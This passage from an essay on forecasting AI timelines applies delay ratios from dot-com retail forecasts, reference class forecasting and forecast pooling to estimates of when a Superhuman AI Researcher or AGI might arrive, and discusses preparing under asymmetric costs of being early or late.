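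Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models are becoming difficult to assess. In one METR test, Claude Mythos Preview could handle software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, about the most that the test could measure.

Anthropic has also published results on specific research tasks. In one, Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. It achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold one in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly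 to full-size models.

Choosing what to work on is the part of research that people still do best. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a better next step. A judge preferred suggestions from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and from the best model of April 2026 in 64%. The trend is interesting, but the comparison favored the models because Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers went wrong.

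Faster coding also speeds up research by less than it may seem. A July note by METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

β is the share of researchers' time spent coding. If AI multiplies code output by M and helps with nothing else, research output rises by a factor of M^β. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024. If coding takes half of researchers' time, an eightfold increase in code would make researchers about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8).

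If labour and computing power are equally important, putting 2.8 into Cotra's chain of estimates implies that methods would improve about 1.7 times as fast as before, and AI overall about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. That is near the bottom of METR's range. The estimate could be too high because lines of code overstate the gain in coding. It could be too low because AI surely helps with some other work, and because the figures are from the spring and the models have improved since. Epoch AI also found signs of rising output per contributor to OpenAI's Codex software, but it relied on AI judges to estimate the effort and warns that the results don't prove that AI caused the rise.

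Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the acceleration into dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
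| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but all five methods use evidence from the same company, much of it from the same report. The February date is the weakest, because it comes from the few extreme runs of a model that had just made a bad prediction. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no strong conclusion. The straight-line methods are more persuasive because they don't assume that AI will speed up research any further, though if it does, their dates are too late.

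Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose AI capability doubles in six months. If each further doubling takes 30% less time than the last, five doublings take 17 months. If each takes 20% longer because the remaining ideas are harder to find, five doublings take 45 months. After two doublings the paths are only three months apart, so they would be hard to tell apart in early data.

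Forrester had the same problem with its growth spiral in online shopping, because it couldn't tell when the feedback would weaken. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. Anthropic says the trend could stall if good research judgement needs a new idea rather than more computing power, or if chips and electricity run short. It thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve, with no sign of flattening.

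So the feedback is a good reason not to use the delays in online shopping to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, but it is weaker evidence for any particular arrival year.

### AI that does part of the work of adoption

AI could also spread faster than the internet because it can do some of the work that adoption requires. Companies kept their old electronic ordering systems in 2001 partly because those systems were deeply embedded in how they worked. An AI agent can rewrite such systems, which the internet couldn't do. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years.

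AI can't speed up every step of adoption. Suppose a hospital needs three years of technical work to adopt a new system and two more years for approvals, contracts and training. If AI does the technical work ten times faster, the total falls from five years to 2.3. Even if the technical work took no time, the other steps would take two years.

A similar bottleneck has already appeared in computer security. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in the first weeks of a project to protect important software, and that fixing them became the slow part. The company expects human review to slow its own programming in the same way if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. AI will therefore probably spread faster than the internet did, but by much less than its speed at individual tasks would suggest, and stricter regulation could keep it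 from spreading any faster than the internet at all.

### Choosing a reference class

All such comparisons use reference class forecasting, which predicts a case from the results of similar past cases. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. Kahneman's favourite example was a team he belonged to that was writing a school course. The members expected to finish in about two years, but they took eight. After they made that estimate, one of them, an expert on such projects, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

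Kahneman and Tversky didn't recommend ignoring the details of a case. They suggested starting from the average of the class and moving towards one's own estimate only as far as such estimates had proved reliable:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. If the teams that finished took 8.5 years on average and r was 0.2, a two-year estimate would become 7.2 years.

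The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a practical tool for construction. In 2004, British government guidance based on his data from earlier projects advised planners to add 40% to the estimated cost of a railway for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. This works because there are dozens of finished railways and a new railway clearly belongs in the same class, so planners can't justify comparing it with bridges just because bridges have smaller overruns.

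People can disagree about which class AI belongs in. The table applies different past forecasting errors to a hypothetical 2026 forecast that some AI milestone will arrive in 2036.

| Reference class | Delay ratio | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| Online retail forecasts, median of seventeen | 0.9 | 2035 |
| Progress against *AI 2027* | 1.3 to 1.5 | 2039 to 2041 |
| Long-sought inventions: fusion power | at least 3.5 | 2062 or later |
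| Long-sought inventions: powered flight | 0.04 | 2027 |

The figures behind the retail median range from 0.7 or lower to 3.0. The figures for *AI 2027* come from the AI Futures Project, which first put progress at 65% of the scenario's pace and later at about 75%. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades, but no power company sells fusion electricity yet. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that man wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

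A forecaster can justify a late date by choosing fusion as the comparison, or an early one by choosing flight. Both are famous because the forecasts were so wrong, so they don't show the typical error. The classes also overlap, since Herbert Simon's chess forecast, with a delay ratio of 4, is both a past AI forecast and a forecast of a long-sought invention. Past AI forecasts are probably the best of the three classes for a capability timeline, but they have also missed in both directions, because Simon's forecast was too early and the benchmark forecasts of 2022 were much too cautious.

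### Appeals to the "outside view"

Forecasters often call this kind of reasoning the outside view, and reasoning from the details of a case the inside view. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, argued that people should drop both terms. He had heard "outside view" used for extending trends, deferring to experts, distrusting anything that sounds weird, and plain intuition. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, yet all of them benefited from the good reputation that reference class forecasting had earned in studies.

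One of Kokotajlo's examples closely resembles the internet argument: somebody feels that things usually take longer than people expect, and so doubles an AI timeline without looking for data. The doubling comes from intuition, and other biases might push the other way. Kokotajlo also mocks the claim that we must use the outside view because nobody has seen an AI takeoff. Past cases would be much more useful, he says, if we had seen many takeoffs. Corrections like the doubling usually lengthen timelines, and he now works on some of the shortest, but his criticism is right whatever his motives.

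Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a stricter test, under which a comparison is only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Online shopping, broadband and internet traffic all needed millions of people to sign up, buy or click, but a Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't. By this test, the internet is only an analogy for it.

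The best reply to Kokotajlo is that people do misuse the term "outside view", but the distinction behind it is worth keeping. As one reviewer of *Taboo "Outside View"* put it, some arguments rely on patterns and others on mechanisms, and it helps to know which kind one is making. Detailed theories of complicated events often fail, so even a rough pattern can be a useful check. Around 1990 the roboticist Hans Moravec thought computers had recently reached the intelligence of insects. In 1998 Nick Bostrom put that milestone in the 1970s, and around 2020 people were saying the same of the latest systems. Anyone who knew this history had good reason to distrust a timeline based on the newest comparison with insects, even without finding the mistake in it.

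Freedom to choose the class doesn't necessarily make forecasts unreliable either. Every question in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments allowed several classes, and good forecasters still did well. But most of those questions were about elections, wars and prices a year or so ahead, with plenty of past cases. Transformative AI has far fewer similar cases. A sensible compromise is to name the class, give its results, and show how the answer changes with another reasonable class.

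### Which AI forecasts resemble internet forecasts

The internet record applies best to forecasts of people or firms adopting AI products they can already buy. Forecasting the share of hospitals that will use AI to write up patient notes in 2030 is much like forecasting the share of homes with broadband. The hospital share has a ceiling, can be checked with public surveys, and won't rise until organisations change. Forecasts of AI revenue also closely resemble earlier forecasts of online retail sales, although AI revenue has grown much faster than those sales did after 1999.

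For now, predictions about which AI company will win fit fairly well in the same class as internet forecasts, but they would fit much worse if one company's automated researchers let it pull steadily ahead.

A prediction that AI will raise productivity by some amount over ten years depends on the slow changes in firms that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and economists both overestimated and underestimated such changes during the internet era. If the prediction assumes AI that can do nearly all office work, it also depends on a forecast of AI's capabilities.

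The record of internet forecasts is least useful for predicting when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive and how fast AI would improve afterwards. Internet adoption depended on household demand, but building such a system does not, and no internet forecast concerned a technology that could help build its successor. Forecasts of AI benchmarks, research speed and earlier AI milestones are closer comparisons, though their record is short and uneven.

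## Adjusting a current AI forecast by the past record

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) suggested moving an estimate towards the average of its reference class, but warned that nobody had tested their method systematically.

They also noted that some forecasts, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, are nearly unique, a problem that also affects AI timelines. Their partial solution was to change the units. Two development projects may have nothing in common, but we can still compare the percentages by which they ran over budget. Delay ratios allow the same kind of comparison for dates.

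For AI timelines, the procedure could go like this:

1. State the milestone, the date of the forecast, the date it names and any conditions.
2. Sort the claim as a forecast of capability, adoption, winners or impact.
3. Choose a class of past forecasts and list their errors.
4. Multiply the lead time by the whole range of those errors, rather than just the average.
5. Combine the result with the direct evidence about AI, using an explicit weight.

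The first step matters because people often apply evidence about one milestone to another. Lifland and colleagues forecast both a Superhuman AI Researcher and AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report on Anthropic is evidence only about the first milestone. People with long timelines often think that expert-level work in other fields will need data that AI companies have yet to collect, and METR didn't study that. So each milestone needs its own correction and weight.

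### Two worked corrections

The delay ratios for forecasts of online shopping run from about 0.7 to 3.3. The highest is for Forrester's August 2000 forecast for 2003. The first full year in which sales exceeded the forecast was 2010, so it took ten years instead of three, a ratio of 3.3. Interpolating between years in the Census Bureau series gives 3.0.

The table applies this range to a short and a long AI forecast. Lifland and colleagues say only that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, so the table's date, the end of that year, is an assumption. The long forecast is the expert median from the Forecasting Research Institute, and it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

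| | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Superhuman AI Researcher | AGI |
| Issued | November 2026 | spring 2026 |
| Date named | end of 2027 | 2050 |
| Lead time | about 1.1 years | about 24 years |
| Date if the delay ratio is 0.7 | August 2027 | about 2043 |
| Date if the delay ratio is 3.3 | August 2030 | about 2105 |

Differing definitions inflate the high end of both ranges. By Forrester's own count, which included travel, the same forecast's delay ratio was only about 1.4. Applying Forrester's predicted growth to the official total for 2000 instead gives a target of about $101 billion, which sales reached between 2005 and 2006, for a ratio of about 1.9. Ratios of 1.4 to 1.9 move the long forecast to between 2060 and the early 2070s, and the short one to between mid-2028 and the start of 2029.

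The low end of the range may still be too high. In 1997 Forrester predicted $7.2 billion of online sales for 2000, but Business 2.0 later put 1998 sales at just over $8 billion. If that count is right, sales reached the forecast level in at most about a year instead of three. Applying that ratio of one third to an AI forecast of 2050 would move it to 2034.

### Why the two camps stay apart

The correction multiplies the lead time, so it barely moves the shortest forecasts. Even if we apply the longest delay to the short forecast and the shortest delay to the long one, they still end up in 2030 and 2043, respectively. Moving a forecast from the end of 2027 to 2050 would take a delay ratio of about 20, five times the ratio for Herbert Simon's chess forecast.

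This is partly a weakness of the method. Somebody who predicts superhuman AI for next month gets a correction of only a few weeks, however unreasonable the prediction. Kahneman and Tversky noticed a similar problem in planning, where people who add a safety margin to their first estimate usually stay too close to it.

It might also be wrong to multiply at all. By the official count, Forrester's forecast came true about six years late. If forecasts tend to miss by the same number of years whatever the lead time, a six-year delay would move the short forecast to the end of 2033 and the long one to 2056. Mullins's data on old technology forecasts suggest that errors grow roughly in proportion to lead time, but she only studied forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. For a one-year forecast, a delay of several years is quite possible.

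Most of the retail forecasts looked three to five years ahead, so they are weak evidence about errors over one year or 24 years. There is some more direct evidence from AI for short lead times. Todd found that developments company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months, a delay ratio of between 1 and 3. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, one-year forecasts were much more accurate for benchmark scores than for revenue.

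At least one forecast with a long lead time seems to have been far too late. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the delay ratio is about 0.06, which would move the AGI forecast from 2050 to late 2027. A single example doesn't justify that correction, particularly one that people remember because it was so surprising. But it shows that the error in a forecast for 2050 could fall far outside the range from online shopping.

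### Averaging two forecasts

The last step combines the corrected forecast with the original one, which already includes the direct evidence about AI. We could average the two dates, but that would hide how uncertain each forecast is. It is better to average the probabilities they give for each date:

P(t) = w × B(t) + (1 − w) × D(t)

Here D(t) is the original forecast's probability that the milestone arrives by date t, B(t) is the same probability after the base-rate correction, and w is the weight on B(t). Statisticians call this weighted average a linear pool. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, explains that the pool's spread includes the disagreement between the forecasts as well as the uncertainty within each. For example, if two forecasts are centred on 2030 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of five years,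 their equally weighted pool has a standard deviation of about 11 years, mostly because their centres are 20 years apart.

Calculating the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 requires a full probability distribution, which neither published forecast provides. The numbers below are therefore assumptions:

- The short forecast gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 62% chance of arriving by February 2028, 78% by August 2029, 85% by the end of 2030 and 90% by October 2032.
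- The long forecast gives AGI a 3% chance by the end of 2030. This roughly extends the panel's published figures backwards and includes the chance that AGI never arrives.
- The delay ratio is equally likely to be 0.7, 1.5 or 3.3. This leans towards delay, since the median retail ratio was 0.9.

If the true delay ratio is 3.3, the milestone arrives by the end of 2030 only if the original forecast had it arriving by February 2028, which has a 62% chance. For ratios of 1.5 and 0.7, the cut-off dates are August 2029 and October 2032, with chances of 78% and 90%. The average of the three chances, 77%, is B for the short forecast. The same calculation leaves the long forecast at about 3%.

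| Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 | No correction | 20% weight | 50% weight | 80% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short forecast, all three ratios | 85% | 83% | 81% | 78% |
| Short forecast, ratio of 3.3 only | 85% | 80% | 74% | 67% |
| Long forecast, all three ratios | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Even a weight of 80% lowers the short forecast by only seven percentage points. The second row is based on only the worst forecast of the dot-com boom. This has a larger effect, but a Superhuman AI Researcher by 2030 is still twice as likely as not.

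Averaging the two camps' forecasts makes far more difference than adjusting for the retail record. The panel's definition of AGI is fairly close to AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Suppose someone with short timelines gives this an 80% chance by the end of 2030 and the panel gives it 3%. Weights of 20%, 50% and 80% on the panel then produce averages of about 65%, 42% and 18%. A panel's median is another forecast of the same event, though people sometimes call it a base rate. The choice of what to average can therefore shorten or lengthen a timeline a lot, even if the retail record isn't used.

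### Choosing the weight

Wang and colleagues report that giving each forecast equal weight is surprisingly hard to beat. Complicated weights based on past accuracy should do better in theory, but forecasters have to estimate them from past errors, and mistakes in those estimates often cancel the gain. When there is little historical data, Wang and colleagues recommend simple averages, among other options. The retail record contains only about three independent episodes, too few to estimate a precise weight.

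Equal weights aren't always sensible, though, because adding an inaccurate forecast can make an average worse. Most of this research also concerns quantities that people forecast repeatedly, such as economic growth. A 50% weight on the record of earlier products is reasonable when forecasting the share of hospitals that will buy an AI tool. But even a 20% weight on the record of online shopping seems too high when forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher, because it needs no customers.

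It helps to choose the weight before seeing the result, because somebody who tries several weights and keeps the one with the most believable date has only added another opinion. *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts* (Harvey, 2005) advises forecasters to average a judgment and a statistical forecast instead of using more judgment to combine them. It also recommends keeping records of whether past adjustments helped.

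Averages can also be too cautious. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing forecasts makes poor use of the forecasters' combined information, and they propose pushing it further from the middle. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) discusses the same problem for yes-or-no events. Suppose two people start from even odds, see separate pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 80%. Their average is 80%, but somebody who saw both should be about 94% sure.

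That doesn't justify making the averages in the table more extreme, because the corrected forecast is the original with its lead times stretched and contains no separate evidence about AI. Making an average more extreme could be justified if it combined the views of two AI researchers who had studied different companies, since each might have evidence the other lacked.

A forecaster's own record might be a better guide to correcting an AI forecast than the record of online shopping forecasts. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a person. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. If the panel generally underestimates AI progress this much, its AGI date should move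 earlier.

But such corrections can go out of date quickly, and Wang and colleagues warn that forecasters' biases vary over time. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project found that progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, the scenario's path from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 after all. The February calculation was reasonable, but anyone who treated it as a permanent correction would have had to drop it the same year.

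### Correcting the same error twice

Many forecasters already adjust for people's tendency to be wrong about technology before they publish. Suppose that in 2026 a model predicts a date of 2030. The forecaster thinks such models give dates that are too early, so they add 50% to the four-year wait and publish 2032. A reader who knows the same history and adds another 50% to the resulting six years gets 2035, which corrects for the same error twice.

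Todd gives an example of the first adjustment. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the old rate, so he based many of his forecasts on a rate halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and those forecasts were too slow. A reader who had also discounted them for hype would have been further off.

The old internet forecasts were also final, published figures, and Jupiter described its own as conservative, so the retail delay ratios measure the error left after the analysts' own adjustments. The double-counting objection therefore holds only if today's AI forecasters correct themselves more than analysts did in 2000. That may well be true of those who publish their models and grade their old predictions. If the model's unadjusted date is available, a reader can start from that instead. Otherwise, giving the correction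 less weight is a reasonable compromise.

### Widening a forecast or shifting it

If technology forecasts are unreliable, the range of dates in an AI forecast should be wider. The range should shift only if past errors mostly ran in one direction, yet people often conclude from unreliability alone that AI will arrive later than forecasters expect. Kahneman and Tversky likewise treat overconfident ranges and badly placed estimates as separate problems with separate remedies.

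The two corrections can have opposite effects on the chance of early arrival. Take a hypothetical 2026 forecast with a median of 2036 and an 80% range from 2030 to 2051, so that there is a 10% chance of arrival by 2030. (The calculation assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of lead times.)

| | Median | 80% range | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 2036 | 2030 to 2051 | 10% |
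| Shifted later, with lead times 50% longer | 2041 | 2032 to 2064 | 3% |
| Widened, with the same median | 2036 | mid-2028 to 2066 | 20% |

Shifting the forecast later cuts the chance of early arrival by about two thirds, while widening its range doubles that chance. For a forecast with a median before 2030, such as the AI Futures Project's, widening the range instead lowers the chance of arrival by 2030.

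Measured against the official count, the retail forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low, so the record supports widening the range of an AI forecast much more clearly than moving it earlier or later. Someone who cites the dot-com bubble as a reason to stop worrying about the next few years is moving the forecast later, which these data don't justify.

### Forecasts from people with something to sell

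Companies that sell AI have a reason to predict fast progress. In January 2025, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The end of 2027 was then about three years away. Multiplying those three years by Todd's delay ratios for company leaders, which run from 1 to 3, gives an arrival date between the end of 2027 and the end of 2033. Those ratios come from claims about the next six months, so they may not hold over three years.

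Commercial interest can also make forecasts too low. Loss-making dot-coms benefited from revenue forecasts they could beat, and an AI company might understate what its models can do to avoid regulation or to keep rivals unsure of its progress. People with nothing to sell make large errors too. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed that by July. A forecaster's motive is a reason to check their record, but the record is a better guide to how much to adjust the forecast and in which direction.

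### Acting when one error costs more than the other

Someone who has to act needs more than the most likely date, because being late can do much more harm than being early. Goodwin (1996), in *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions*, points out that when some errors are more harmful than others, the single number an organisation calls its forecast is actually a decision. A hospital, for example, may order extra blood in case of a disaster it doesn't expect.

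A single precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above C/L. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would save $10 billion if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of 2030. It should spend the money if the chance of that arrival is above 10%. Every figure for the short forecast in the averaging table, from 67% to 85%, is far above that. The retail correction would change the decision only if the preparations cost at least two thirds of what they saved. The decision depends much more on whether the government believes the short forecast at all than on this correction.

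The same reasoning can set a deadline. Suppose that each year of being ready too early costs a, and each year of being ready too late costs b. The expected cost is lowest if preparations finish on the date t at which:

chance of arrival by t = a / (a + b)

If being ready too late is four times as bad as being ready too early, the best date to be ready is when the chance that the AI has arrived reaches 20%. On the expert panel's figures, this is about 2039, eleven years before its headline date. *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives transformative AI a median arrival date of 2038 and a 10% chance of arriving within three years. If being late is nine times as bad, the best date on his forecast is early 2029. So even people with long timelines may have good reason to prepare soon.

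Some slow projects may still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and in March he gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. If its arrival would make the book worthless, the book would still keep about 80% of its expected value. With the short forecast's assumed 85% chance, it would keep only about 15%, although that forecast is for a narrower milestone and a book might remain useful after AI research is automated.

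Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it depends on 2027 and has no fallback. A charity that spent all its reserves expecting everything to be settled in 2027 would have nothing left for 2028 if it was wrong. It could instead pay for urgent work first and keep enough money to continue.
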